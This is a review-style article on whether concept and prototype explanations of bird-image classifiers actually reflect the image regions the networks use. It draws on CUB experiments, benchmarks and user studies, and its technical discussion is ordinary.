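A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7 per cent of the image, so a randomly chosen patch would typically fall that close to the tail about 7 per cent of the time. With class-level labels, the patches for tail concepts were near the tail less often than that, although the chance rate is somewhat lower for parts near the edge of the picture.

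The 80 per cent for the head is not necessarily a success, because a model that always used the face would also score highly on head concepts, even without judging bill shape from the bill. This may be why the figure fell to 59 per cent with image-level labels, even though the model was then better at locating most other parts.

These percentages count only hits, so the evidence that the misses fell largely on the head comes from Saralajew and colleagues' own description and the patches they display. For several concepts, they show the five highest-scoring patches. Under class-level labels, these are often on the head even when the concept concerns another part. The head is useful for identifying species, which would explain this pattern. The pattern also fits the occlusion results, in which the model responded strongly to blurring parts of the head and only weakly to blurring other parts.

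A stricter test compared two parts that can have the same attribute, such as a white throat and a white belly. With class-level labels, the patch was closer to the named part than to the other 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With image-level labels, this rose to only 56.9 per cent.

The change of labels is the best evidence that class-level labels cause much of the bias towards the head, because the network design and the photographs stayed the same. The change also lowered accuracy. The model trained on image-level labels predicted them with only 74.8 per cent accuracy, and its scores identified only 25 per cent of the birds.

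Image-level labels weaken the shortcut but don't remove it. If workers ticked "black wing" for 35 of a species' 60 photographs, a model that uses only the species to score the concept would have grounds for a score of just 35/60, or 0.58, and looking at the wing can improve its predictions. If workers ticked it for 57 of the 60, the species alone would justify a score of 0.95, and looking at the wing would improve the predictions little.

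This could be one reason the scores for tails and legs stayed so low. Saralajew and colleagues suggest others: these parts are small, lie at the edge of the bird and are hard to locate on a coarse grid. Their results don't show which of these explanations are correct.

### Concepts that occur together

A network can also use one concept as a proxy for another without recognising the species. Heidemann and colleagues measured the correlations between pairs of CUB's concepts and found that 119 of the 5,095 pairs they could analyse had a correlation above 0.6. The strongest correlations were mostly between the same colour on neighbouring parts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown, or yellow underparts and a yellow belly.

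They then compared each concept's accuracy on two sets of photographs. In one set, both concepts of a pair were present or both were absent, and in the other, only one was present. The more strongly two concepts were correlated, the less accurate the network was on photographs that showed only one of them, as one would expect if it sometimes used one concept to predict the other.

Birds differ in too many ways for pictures of them to show that the correlation was the cause, so Heidemann and colleagues generated pictures of simple 3D shapes, in which they could control how often two shapes appeared together. One pair was a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). They tested the trained networks on pictures in which the shapes appeared independently. The torus remained easy to recognise at every level of correlation. Accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation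 reached about 0.9, and with less training data it fell at lower correlations. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, accuracy was 99.5 per cent for the torus and 43.1 per cent for the icosphere.

The network had learned the easier shape and used it to predict both. The same could happen with a bird's head and tail, if the head is easier to recognise. But accuracy doesn't always fall for only one shape. When cubes and spheres always appeared together, it fell for both, to 66.1 per cent for cubes and 78.4 per cent for spheres.

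Heidemann and colleagues also trained a separate network for each shape. The correlated pairs still had similar problems, so one concept can become a proxy for another without a shared network. The pictures also had no species or other classes, so correlation between concepts is enough to cause this by itself.

In CUB, the correlation between crown and forehead features can explain why a network might judge the crown from the forehead. Correlations between pairs of parts explain less convincingly why a network would predict the tail from the head, since the strongest ones are between parts close together. A network that recognizes the species can link distant parts, because it combines many features of the head that may each be only weakly correlated with the tail.

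### The same shortcut with playing cards

In 2023, Furby and colleagues suspected that class-level labels caused the spread-out maps they found on CUB. To test this, in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) generated several versions of a dataset, each with 10,000 pictures of three playing cards on varied backgrounds. Each card was a concept, and the class was the poker hand. Every card with a positive label was visible, which isn't always true of a bird's tail in CUB.

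In one version, they dealt the cards at random, and in another they chose the cards to give equal numbers of each type of hand, which still allowed many combinations. In both versions, 70 to 80 per cent of the positive relevance in LRP maps typically fell on the named card. For a network trained without concept labels, the figure was 30 to 40 per cent, about what an even division among three cards would give.

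A third version imitated CUB's class-level labels. It had only six hands, each always made of the same three cards:

| Hand | Cards |
|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2♥, 3♥, 4♥ |
| Three of a kind | 4♣, 4♦, 4♠ |
| Straight | 3♥, 4♣, 5♦ |
| Flush | 4♦, 6♦, 9♦ |
| Pair | 5♣, 5♦, 10♥ |
| High card | 4♠, 5♦, 10♥ |

The models predicted the cards with an average accuracy of 99.99 per cent, but for most cards little of the relevance fell on the card being predicted. In the pair hand, for example, the maps for the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts marked the five of clubs. The five of clubs appears only in that hand, which always contains the other two cards, so a model can use it to predict them. A model can likewise use a bird's head to identify the species, and so predict its wing or tail.

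The maps did mark the right card for two cards, the four of clubs and the four of spades. Each appears in two hands that have no other card in common, so looking for the card itself is the simplest way to predict it. But the same is true of the three of hearts, the four of diamonds and the five of diamonds, for which the maps didn't mark the right card. Two species that differ only in the tail similarly encourage a network to look at the tail, but the card results show that labels can make the named region the simplest cue without ensuring that the network uses it.

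Furby and colleagues conclude that networks need both accurate labels and varied combinations of concepts. The card results support the need for varied combinations well, since the shortcut appeared even though all the labels were accurate. They don't show whether accurate labels are also necessary, because no version combined inaccurate labels with varied hands.

The researchers also used chest X-rays, with concepts such as fluid around the lungs. They made class-level versions of the data by keeping only the images with one particular combination of findings. Models trained on these versions produced similar maps for all the findings present in an image, whereas models trained on the original image-level labels produced maps that differed between findings. But neither kind of training consistently produced maps that better matched the regions radiologists had outlined. The class-level versions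 also contained far fewer images, so the labels weren't the only difference.

All these results depend on attribution maps, which have the weaknesses described earlier. The contrast between the card datasets is more reliable than any single map, because the researchers used the same method and a similar network throughout. A fault in LRP alone could explain the contrast only if the fault varied with how the cards were dealt.

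### What remains uncertain about the eye

Several kinds of evidence help explain why a head would stand in for another part. The head is a good guide to the species, training on class-level labels rewards the use of any such guide, and changing the labels moved a local model's evidence towards other parts. The evidence for the eye is much weaker. It is only a remark by Furby and colleagues in 2023 that strong relevance appeared most often at the eye in their LRP maps. They didn't test whether the networks needed the eye.

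Saralajew and colleagues' experiments don't settle the question, because they group the eye with the rest of the head. A 33-pixel patch centred on the eye also covers some of its surroundings, and with a 34-pixel tolerance it may also count as a hit for the bill.

The eye's colour or shape might help to identify the species, but many birds have dark, round eyes, so the markings around the eye may be more informative. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, a yellow eyebrow is one of the concepts that distinguish Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow. The network might also use the eye as a landmark for finding the head. Or the maps may exaggerate the eye's importance because it is a small dark spot with a sharp edge, and LRP maps can retain such structure from the photograph even when much of the network is random. To help tell these possibilities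 apart, one could blur only the eye and compare the effect on wing and tail scores with the effect of blurring an equally small patch elsewhere on the head.

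## Do patches and features the network finds for itself match bird parts?

Concept bottleneck models learn from lists of named attributes. Other networks receive only species labels and find their own features, which people then name. Such a network can't use the wrong region for "wing colour: black", because nobody has given it that concept. But its explanation still attributes part of the score to a patch of the photograph, and a reader who sees a bird's head in the patch will assume that the network compared heads.

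### This looks like that

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed the best-known network of this kind, ProtoPNet. From a photograph cropped to the bird, a convolutional network computes a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Every species has ten *prototypes*, which are vectors of the same length, so CUB's 200 species have 2,000 in total. ProtoPNet measures the distance between a prototype $p$ and every cell $z$ of the photograph $x$, converts the distances into similarities and keeps the highest:

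$$s_p(x)=\max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. Without it, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.62.

The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities. The species' own prototypes start with a weight of 1, and those of other species start with −0.5. The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one of that species' prototypes matched best on the head, with a similarity of 6.499, and another matched best on the wing, with 4.392. With weights of 1, these two would add 10.891 to the woodpecker's score.

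ProtoPNet is trained without part labels. Training reduces the error in predicting species, pulls at least one cell of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes all the photograph's cells away from the prototypes of other species. ProtoPNet then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype has a picture. To choose the patch for a prototype, the software enlarges the 7-by-7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle around the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest similarity. It does the same for the new photograph, and the user sees the two patches side by side.

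With six base networks, ProtoPNet identified 76.1 to 80.2 per cent of the birds, at most 3.5 percentage points fewer than the same network without prototypes. According to the survey *This looks like what?* (2025), researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable because a simple linear layer computes its decision from the prototypes alone, and the prototypes represent real parts of the data.

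This is a good reason to trust the similarity scores, but not the patches. Although each prototype is the vector of a real cell, that cell can hold information from pixels well outside the area it sits over, so enlarged maps can misplace evidence. The match may therefore have come from outside the rectangle shown in either photograph.

### Similar to the network, different to people

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether a ProtoPNet's matches look alike to people. They added noise too faint to see, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, to make a prototype match a different place in the image. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach better than its head.

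They repeated this on 200 correctly classified CUB photographs, trying to move each of the five best-matching prototypes. At least one moved in 99.5 per cent of the photographs for a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18 and in 93.0 per cent for one built on ResNet-34. Moving any one of five prototypes is a generous criterion for success, and noise like this doesn't occur in ordinary photographs.

Their other experiment used a more realistic disturbance, heavy JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in a photograph. They compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species. The resulting networks identified 80 to 82 per cent of the test birds when the test photographs of those same species were compressed, but only 45 to 50 per cent when no test photographs were. The networks had learned to use the traces, but a user looking at the matching patches would see only two similar pieces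 of bird.

In both experiments, the network may well have used the patch it displayed, but relied on something in it that people don't notice. The researchers added the noise only to the patches involved in the match, and compression leaves traces throughout the image, including inside the displayed patch. Neither experiment therefore shows that the patches were in the wrong place.

Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately disturbed photographs cut the noise's success rate to 34 and 27 per cent, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Randomly compressing training photographs of all species reduced accuracy much less. Accuracy was then 75 to 78 per cent with or without compression, and the similarities varied less, though compression still affected them.

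### Prototypes that wander between parts

A prototype that stands for a head should match heads in other photographs. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measured this with CUB's 15 keypoints. For each test photograph of a prototype's species, they drew a 72-by-72-pixel box around the best match and recorded which keypoints it contained. They counted a prototype as consistent if the box contained the same keypoint in at least 80 per cent of the photographs. The *consistency score* is the share of prototypes that pass.

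ProtoPNet scored between 15.1 and 31.6 per cent on five base networks, so most of its prototypes didn't consistently match one part by this standard. One inconsistent prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo matched the wing in some photographs and the belly or feet in others. Huang and colleagues also added random noise and checked whether the box still contained exactly the same keypoints. The resulting *stability score* ranged from 53.8 to 60.4 per cent.

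The consistency score probably favours the head. CUB marks the left and right wings as separate keypoints, and most side-on photographs show only one of them clearly. If half of the birds face each way, a prototype that always matches the visible wing has each wing's keypoint in its box only about half the time, so it fails. A prototype that always matches the beak passes, because the beak is a single keypoint visible from both sides.

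The score also doesn't check whether a species' ten prototypes differ from each other, so all ten would pass even if they all matched the beak. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), prototypes tend to gather on the single most useful region unless training prevents it. In an example from *Diverse by Design* (2026), five of a ProtoPNet's prototypes matched the background and several others matched the same wing pattern. To fix this, the paper's model gives each prototype its own attention head, a separate component that weights the cells, and reaches 81.57 per cent accuracy. Some of its prototypes still matched the background until training also favoured the bird itself.

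Huang and colleagues raised the consistency score on ResNet-34 from 15.1 to 70.6 per cent and accuracy from 79.2 to 84.0 per cent. Simple changes to ProtoPNet, such as a different similarity function and a penalty for prototypes that resemble each other, produced most of the gain in consistency, bringing it to 52.9 per cent. Letting each species' score depend only on its own prototypes raised it to 67.5 per cent. This removes a conflict in ProtoPNet, where a chipping sparrow's wing prototype has to match that species' wing but not the nearly identical wing of a field sparrow.

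The last three points came from a penalty that makes the similarities between cells in the deep layers resemble those in the shallow layers. Shallow cells draw on small areas of the photograph, so the penalty should help deep cells stay tied to the pixels beneath them. But the consistency score can't confirm this, because it uses only the position of the best match on the enlarged map.

Later papers also report these scores. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) adds prototypes to an already trained classifier and reports consistency 3.8 to 9.4 points higher than earlier work on four base networks. *OPAL* (2026) scores 50.5 for consistency and 75.9 for stability. In its comparison, LucidPPN was the most consistent model, possibly because it trains with automatically generated part outlines. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts both scores to FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds with more precise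 part labels than CUB's keypoints.

### Changing everything except the patch

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether the displayed patch is the region the network uses by keeping the patch fixed and changing the rest of the photograph. For the best-matching prototype in every CUB test photograph, they drew a rectangle around the top 10 per cent of the enlarged similarity map. An optimiser then changed only the pixels outside the rectangle to lower the prototype's similarity as far as it could in 40 steps. If the match depended only on the displayed patch, the similarity would stay the same.

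On average, ProtoPNet's similarity fell by 23.7 per cent, and 13.5 more prototypes of other species overtook the one under attack. Accuracy fell from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent. The rectangle also moved. Sacha and colleagues measured this movement as one minus the intersection over union of the old and new rectangles, and it was 24.0 per cent.

They also tested three successors. ProtoTree arranges the prototypes in a decision tree, ProtoPool shares them between species, and TesNet compares vectors by projection instead of distance. The table combines their results with those of Huang and colleagues, all for ResNet-34. The two groups trained their models separately.

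| Model | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Fall in similarity (%) | Movement of rectangle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 6.5 | 27.7 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 23.7 | 24.0 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 11.2 | 31.8 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 3.4 | 16.0 |

TesNet did best on every measure, but the order of the other models depended on the measure. ProtoTree had the least consistent prototypes, yet its similarity fell much less than ProtoPNet's. Whether a prototype returns to the same body part in every photograph is evidently a separate property from whether it depends only on the displayed patch.

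Sacha and colleagues reduced the problem with two changes to training. They passed each photograph through the network twice, hiding everything outside the highlighted area the second time, and penalised any difference between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles of the photographs with grey or noise. With both changes, ProtoPNet's similarity fell by only 1.7 per cent and its accuracy fell from 76.5 to 74.0 per cent. Random covering alone produced much of the improvement, with similarity falling by 5.0 per cent, and raised ordinary accuracy to 78.6 per cent. ProtoPool improved little with either change.

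The repaired networks may still use the rest of the photograph despite these smaller falls. Training with noisy rectangles may have made them more resistant to noise in general, in which case the optimiser would fail even if the match still depended on outside pixels.

In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) kept the image network frozen and learned a fixed set of prototypes from its cells. On a small transformer, the prototype's score fell by only 0.07 per cent in the same test, and accuracy fell only from 85.21 to 84.86 per cent. But the rectangle still moved by 20.3 per cent, which they attribute to inaccurate methods of displaying the match.

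The scale may also partly explain the tiny fall in the score. ProtoQuant converts each cell's similarities into probabilities that sum to 1 over all prototypes, with a setting that strongly favours the closest prototype. As with the CEM's probabilities in the occlusion test, a score close to 1 can therefore barely change even when much of the evidence for it is removed. Results for InfoDisent, another model in the comparison, show that a small fall can be misleading. Its top score fell by 0.11 per cent and its rectangle moved by 0.37 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 83.66 to 67.21 per cent. The altered pixels evidently changed the prediction through other prototypes.

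### Parts with nothing around them

Transformers make it possible to remove the outside influence completely, because they can run on only some of an image's patches. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, ran each displayed region through the network without any of the other image patches. On CUB, the accuracy of five part-based and prototype-based transformers fell by between 33 and 82 points. The researchers then retrained the last layers under the same restriction. The results for three of the five were:

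| Model | Normal accuracy (%) | Regions in isolation (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on a transformer | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |

Some of the immediate fall in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar input, as in an occlusion test, so accuracy after retraining is the better guide. PDiscoFormer, which divides the object into a few parts that it discovers itself, recovered almost all of its accuracy, so its parts contain most of the information it needs. ProtoPNet did not, which suggests that its displayed regions alone can't support its usual accuracy.

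In the opposite test, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced a part's pixels with the image's average colour. The five models still assigned that part 66 to 86 per cent of its original evidence. Their own model, IsoPartFormer, assigned it only 5.9 per cent, so the test can detect a model whose evidence comes from the part.

IsoPartFormer divides the bird into six parts, without part labels, and computes each part's contribution from that part's patches alone. It also computes contributions for pairs of parts, each from that pair's patches alone. The species score is the exact sum of these contributions. The model identified 91.9 per cent of the birds, compared with 92.6 per cent for a version in which all the patches could exchange information. Its reported contributions were also good predictors of the effect of removing a part, with a rank correlation of 0.94, while no earlier model exceeded 0.34.

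Outside information could still affect a part only through its outline, because the model assigns patches to parts using features computed from the whole photograph. Once the outlines are fixed, a part's pixels can't influence the contributions of the other parts, which is a much stronger guarantee than a repaired ProtoPNet offers.

Even this model doesn't divide a bird the way CUB does. Tomczyk and colleagues compared its finest subdivisions with the keypoints using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely two groupings agree. The model scored 51.0, where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. So when a network uses exactly the region it displays, that region may still not be a part that people have a name for.

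### Field marks split and merged

To tell similar species apart, birdwatchers use *field marks*, small features such as a stripe on the crown, which are often finer than CUB's parts. In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) examined whether an ordinary species classifier had learned these marks. They chose two to four marks for each of five species from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's online guide, then outlined them by hand in 300 CUB photographs.

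To find the classifier's own features, they used Concept Relevance Propagation, the method described earlier that computes a separate map for each channel. For a network like ResNet-34, this produces about 8,000 maps per photograph, too many to look through. They kept the 300 most relevant and reduced them to ten with *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which finds ten maps that can be added together in different amounts to approximate each of the 300. They then grouped similar maps from different photographs of the same species.

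For each species, one or two groups matched the experts' marks well, including the cedar waxwing's yellow belly and the white-throated sparrow's black head stripes. Other marks matched less well. The guide treats the two white stripes on a Bohemian waxwing's wing as one mark, but the method found a separate feature for each stripe. For the white-crowned sparrow, the method combined the orange beak and the black-striped crown into one feature, while the guide lists them separately.

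In these cases the maps are in the right place but divide it differently from the guide. This is a different problem from a map on the head when the mark is on the wing, but the usual score, intersection over union, penalises both. Suppose the two wing stripes are equal in size and the crown is three times as large as the beak:

| Map compared with the experts' mark | Share of map inside mark (%) | Share of mark inside map (%) | Intersection over union (%) |
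|---|---|---|---|
| One stripe, compared with both stripes | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Beak and crown, compared with beak | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| Eye, compared with wing stripes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 25 per cent for the beak looks poor, although the map covers the whole beak. Reporting the two shares separately would distinguish between a split mark, a merged mark and a map in the wrong place.

A prototype could also fail the consistency test and still make sense to a person. For example, one that matches yellow feathers wherever they occur might fall on the belly in one photograph and the breast in another. In concept models, the network has less freedom to choose its own division, because people have already named the scores. If the score for an orange beak also depends on a striped crown, its name describes only part of what the network uses.

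Some of the classifier's features matched none of the outlined marks. One group of maps for the white-throated sparrow corresponded to two white wing bars, which the guide mentions but Kondapaneni and colleagues hadn't outlined. They linked a group for the cedar waxwing to the guide's remark that these birds perch on the tips of thin branches. If those maps mark branches, the network uses the background to identify the bird. But the researchers looked for matching text after seeing the maps, and a long species description offers many possible matches. All the methods they compared scored poorly on the cedar waxwing's white undertail, which they suspect the network doesn't detect.

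Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the splits and merges may not come from the network itself, because the factorisation can also separate or combine features. They chose ten maps so that people could take them all in. When they varied the number from 3 to 250, the maps for most species matched the experts' marks better up to about 25 maps and less well after that. With a different number, the beak and crown might have appeared in separate maps.

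Hiding parts of the photograph could help show whether one channel responds to both the beak and the crown, or whether the factorisation merged the maps of separate channels. In the first case, hiding either part should weaken the channel. In the second, hiding the beak should weaken some channels and leave others almost unchanged.

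## Do these explanations mislead the people who read them?

People who use a bird classifier see only its names, maps and patches. Suppose an app identifies a bird as a chickadee, lists "crown colour: black" and highlights the top of the head. A reader may believe that the bird is a chickadee, that the network used the highlighted region, and that it used the black crown visible there.

Any one of these beliefs can be false while the others are true. The network can use the region the map marks and still get the species wrong. It can identify the species correctly from the branch while a faulty map marks the head. Or it can use the marked region but respond to the eye instead of the crown, or to something people don't notice, like the compression traces that Hoffmann and colleagues' networks learned to use.

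Most experiments with people have tested only whether participants believe the predicted species name, because researchers can check the name against the species label. To test what participants believe about the image region or bird part, researchers also have to know what the network used.

### Accepting a wrong name

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the largest set of experiments on bird explanations, recruiting 50 people through Mechanical Turk for each of 19 studies. In one task, participants saw a CUB photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the correct one. The researchers left out the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

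| Explanation | Right predictions accepted (%) | Wrong predictions accepted (%) | Correct answer picked from four, model right (%) | Correct answer picked from four, model wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | – |

Participants shown Grad-CAM maps accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. If a classifier made 1,000 predictions and 800 were right, readers who behaved like these participants would accept 579 of the right predictions and 134 of the 200 wrong ones. About 81 per cent of the predictions they accepted would be right, compared with 80 per cent if they accepted everything. With ProtoPNet's patches, the figure would be about 85 per cent.

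Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. On this account, readers take the prediction as a suggested answer and then find support for it in the map. But some people may say yes to whatever they see. The study had no group without explanations, because a prediction with neither a name nor an explanation would have given participants nothing to judge. The figures therefore show that the explanations didn't help people reject wrong predictions, but they don't show that the explanations made people more willing to accept those predictions.

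Asking participants to choose among four predictions reduces this problem, because each has an explanation and only one can be correct. With Grad-CAM, participants did well when the network was right, but when it was wrong they did little better than the 25 per cent expected by chance. They had probably chosen the most convincing map, which often belonged to the species the network predicted. When asked which of the four species the network had predicted, they identified it 69.2 per cent of the time if the network was correct and 53.6 per cent if it was wrong. So participants could often tell from the maps which species the network had predicted, but this did not help them judge whether the prediction was correct.

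BagNet adds up evidence from small patches, and its heatmap displays that evidence, so the heatmap marks the regions the network used. People still accepted 57.6 per cent of BagNet's wrong predictions, which shows that they can believe a wrong name even when the heatmap is right about the region. A more accurate heatmap can't prevent this kind of mistake if the network misclassified the region it used.

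Participants' confidence in a prediction was almost unrelated to how well its Grad-CAM map fitted the bird. This seems to conflict with *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, which reports that people tend to infer that a system is correct when its map marks informative areas. Both could be true if most maps fitted the bird about equally well, so participants had little difference to respond to. Measuring fit to the whole bird also doesn't show whether people trusted maps more when they marked a useful part, such as the bill.

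Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, included a group without explanations. On photographs of dog breeds, people who saw only the predicted breed and the network's confidence judged 61.7 per cent of the predictions correctly. People who also saw Grad-CAM maps judged 60.6 per cent correctly. In the experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which involved more than 1,500 people, explanations improved decisions when the system was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

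Some pairs of species are especially hard for users to tell apart. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) counts how many users failed to reject particular mistakes. For two of the classifiers it tested, the mistake that misled the most users was identifying a California gull as a western gull, which 21 users of one classifier and 15 of the other failed to reject. Explanations that name parts may be little help with such a pair, because most of the parts would look much the same on both birds.

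### A right name with a wrong explanation

A CBM that predicts leg colour without using the leg can still identify the bird correctly. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) studied a related situation, in which the predicted species is right but the explanation is wrong. Their 136 participants, from novices to experienced birders, first identified birds unaided and then saw a prediction with an explanation, given either in words or as example photographs.

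Incorrect explanations and participants' expertise both affected how much people relied on the predictions and how well they and the system did together. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, report similar effects in a study that also had 136 participants. They also report that the effect of people's cognitive styles on their decisions depended on the kind of explanation.

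These studies show that a faulty explanation can change what people do even when the predicted name is right. But Morrison and colleagues define a faulty explanation as one that fits the prediction poorly. "Leg colour: black" fits a black-legged species even if the network inferred the colour from the head. A knowledgeable reader could notice a list of features that belongs to another species, but could not tell from the list that a correct leg colour came from the wrong part of the image.

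People may be more likely to believe an explanation when the model identifies the bird correctly. According to *How explainable AI affects human performance*, people tend to assume that the features a system used are relevant when its prediction is correct and irrelevant when it is wrong. Users of a CBM that identifies most birds correctly would then often be inclined to believe its list of parts.

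### What people think the network used

An early experiment, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), tested whether people could tell which region a network had used. The researchers trained networks on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, each with a caption printed in it. The caption always matched the picture in some training sets and was often a random word in others. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, so the researchers tested the networks on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied mainly on the picture.

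Fifty people then each looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad attribution maps for one of two networks. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and how confident they were in their answers. They identified the more important cue only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. For one network, they thought the caption mattered more for taxis, when the picture did.

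People may have answered wrongly because the maps were wrong, since even a careful reader can't recover the right answer from a map that marks the wrong region. The confidence ratings are better evidence that people were misled. People were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones, so they apparently couldn't tell when a map was misleading. Margeloiu and colleagues used the same two methods for their maps of leg colour and wing pattern.

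Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked 240 people which attributes of synthetic images a network used. The researchers could check the answers because they controlled how strongly each attribute was linked to the class and measured how much it mattered to the network. Participants who saw concept-based explanations did worse than those who saw only images and the network's predictions for them. Participants who saw counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the prediction to change, did about as well as those without explanations and identified some attributes more accurately.

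This result is probably the most relevant to concept explanations of birds, because it tests whether people know what a network uses. It suggests that watching a network succeed and fail on many photographs could teach people more than its explanations do. But synthetic images with a few adjustable attributes are much simpler than birds, and people may find it harder to work out what a network uses when dozens of features vary together.

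In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that LRP maps helped people learn some of the image features a network was sensitive to, but were of very little help in predicting its output for new images. For example, a user who knows that a network responds to a bird's head can't tell from that which species it will confuse.

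*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that one reason for results like this is that maps can look meaningful to people while being unrelated to the network. Nguyen and colleagues showed one group maps of this kind, made by a separate program that marks the most noticeable object in a picture without using the classifier. On dog breeds, this group judged 61.7 per cent of the predictions correctly, about the same as with Grad-CAM maps or no map. The classifier's own maps apparently gave people no more practical help than the unrelated ones. The researchers didn't ask whether people could tell the two kinds apart.

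Readers may find an explanation map more convincing when it matches what they already know. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* gives the example of skin cancer, where a lesion's border is often important for diagnosis. A map that only traces edges may therefore look as if the network had found a medical sign. A birdwatcher could make a similar mistake with a map that outlines a bird, because the outline includes the bill and the tail. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes an "illusion of interpretability" that arises especially when maps agree with clinical intuition.

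### Seeing a beak in the patch

A reader who knows which region the network used may still be wrong about what it detected there. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the patch it matched, then compared these ratings with the network's similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was only 0.06, so matches with high network scores looked hardly more similar to people than matches with low ones.

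For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations in two tasks were −0.25 and −0.52, but neither was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12). These p-values are consistent with about ten data points, which is too few to support a conclusion. The ProtoTree figure is better evidence that human and network similarity differ. It doesn't show that people were misled, though, because someone who rates two patches as dissimilar has noticed the problem. People are more likely to be misled by patches that look alike to them but that the network matches for some other reason.

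Other studies test whether people can recognise and name the features in an explanation. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a highlighted feature to one of five candidates and described the features in a word or two. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people picked out the image that didn't belong in a set and named what the others had in common. Such tests measure whether readers agree with each other about a feature. If everyone writes "beak", the feature is easy to name, but they may all have missed that the network also depends on the striped crown, as in one of Kondapaneni and colleagues' maps.

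Two further studies suggest that people may not object even when an explanation reveals a problem. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants preferred precise concepts but didn't distinguish usefully general concepts from wrong ones. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants didn't seem to care whether a concept explanation indicated that the system had included the background. Readers might therefore worry less than researchers expect when an explanation of a bird classifier marks a branch.

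No known study has asked people which body part a bird classifier used and then checked their answers against the network. Some have come close. In *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), bird experts judged whether explanations emphasised the attributes relevant to identifying a species, but an explanation can agree with ornithology without describing the network. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025), participants sorted 20 birds using only the system's descriptions. They could do this well if the descriptions were true of the birds, regardless of where in the photographs the system had found the information.

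### Why birdwatchers prefer parts

Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a bird-identification app, for *Help Me Help the AI* (2023). They showed each user three of the app's real identifications, two of them wrong, with four kinds of explanation: heatmaps, similar photographs, named concepts and prototypes. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they made up the explanations and told the participants they had done so.

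Ten of the 20 participants found the heatmaps too coarse or uninformative, often saying that the maps just highlighted the bird. Fourteen chose prototypes as their favourite, and most also liked the named concepts, because both resemble how birdwatchers explain identifications to each other.

This preference probably makes ungrounded part names riskier. A heatmap that covers the whole bird is unlikely to mislead anyone about which part mattered, whereas "black wing" suggests that the wing did. The checks users suggested wouldn't help. One said they would be sceptical if the explanation listed a long beak on a bird without one, and another said the same about red feathers. Such checks catch concepts that don't match the bird, but "black wing" would pass whenever the wing really is black, even if the network predicted it from the head.

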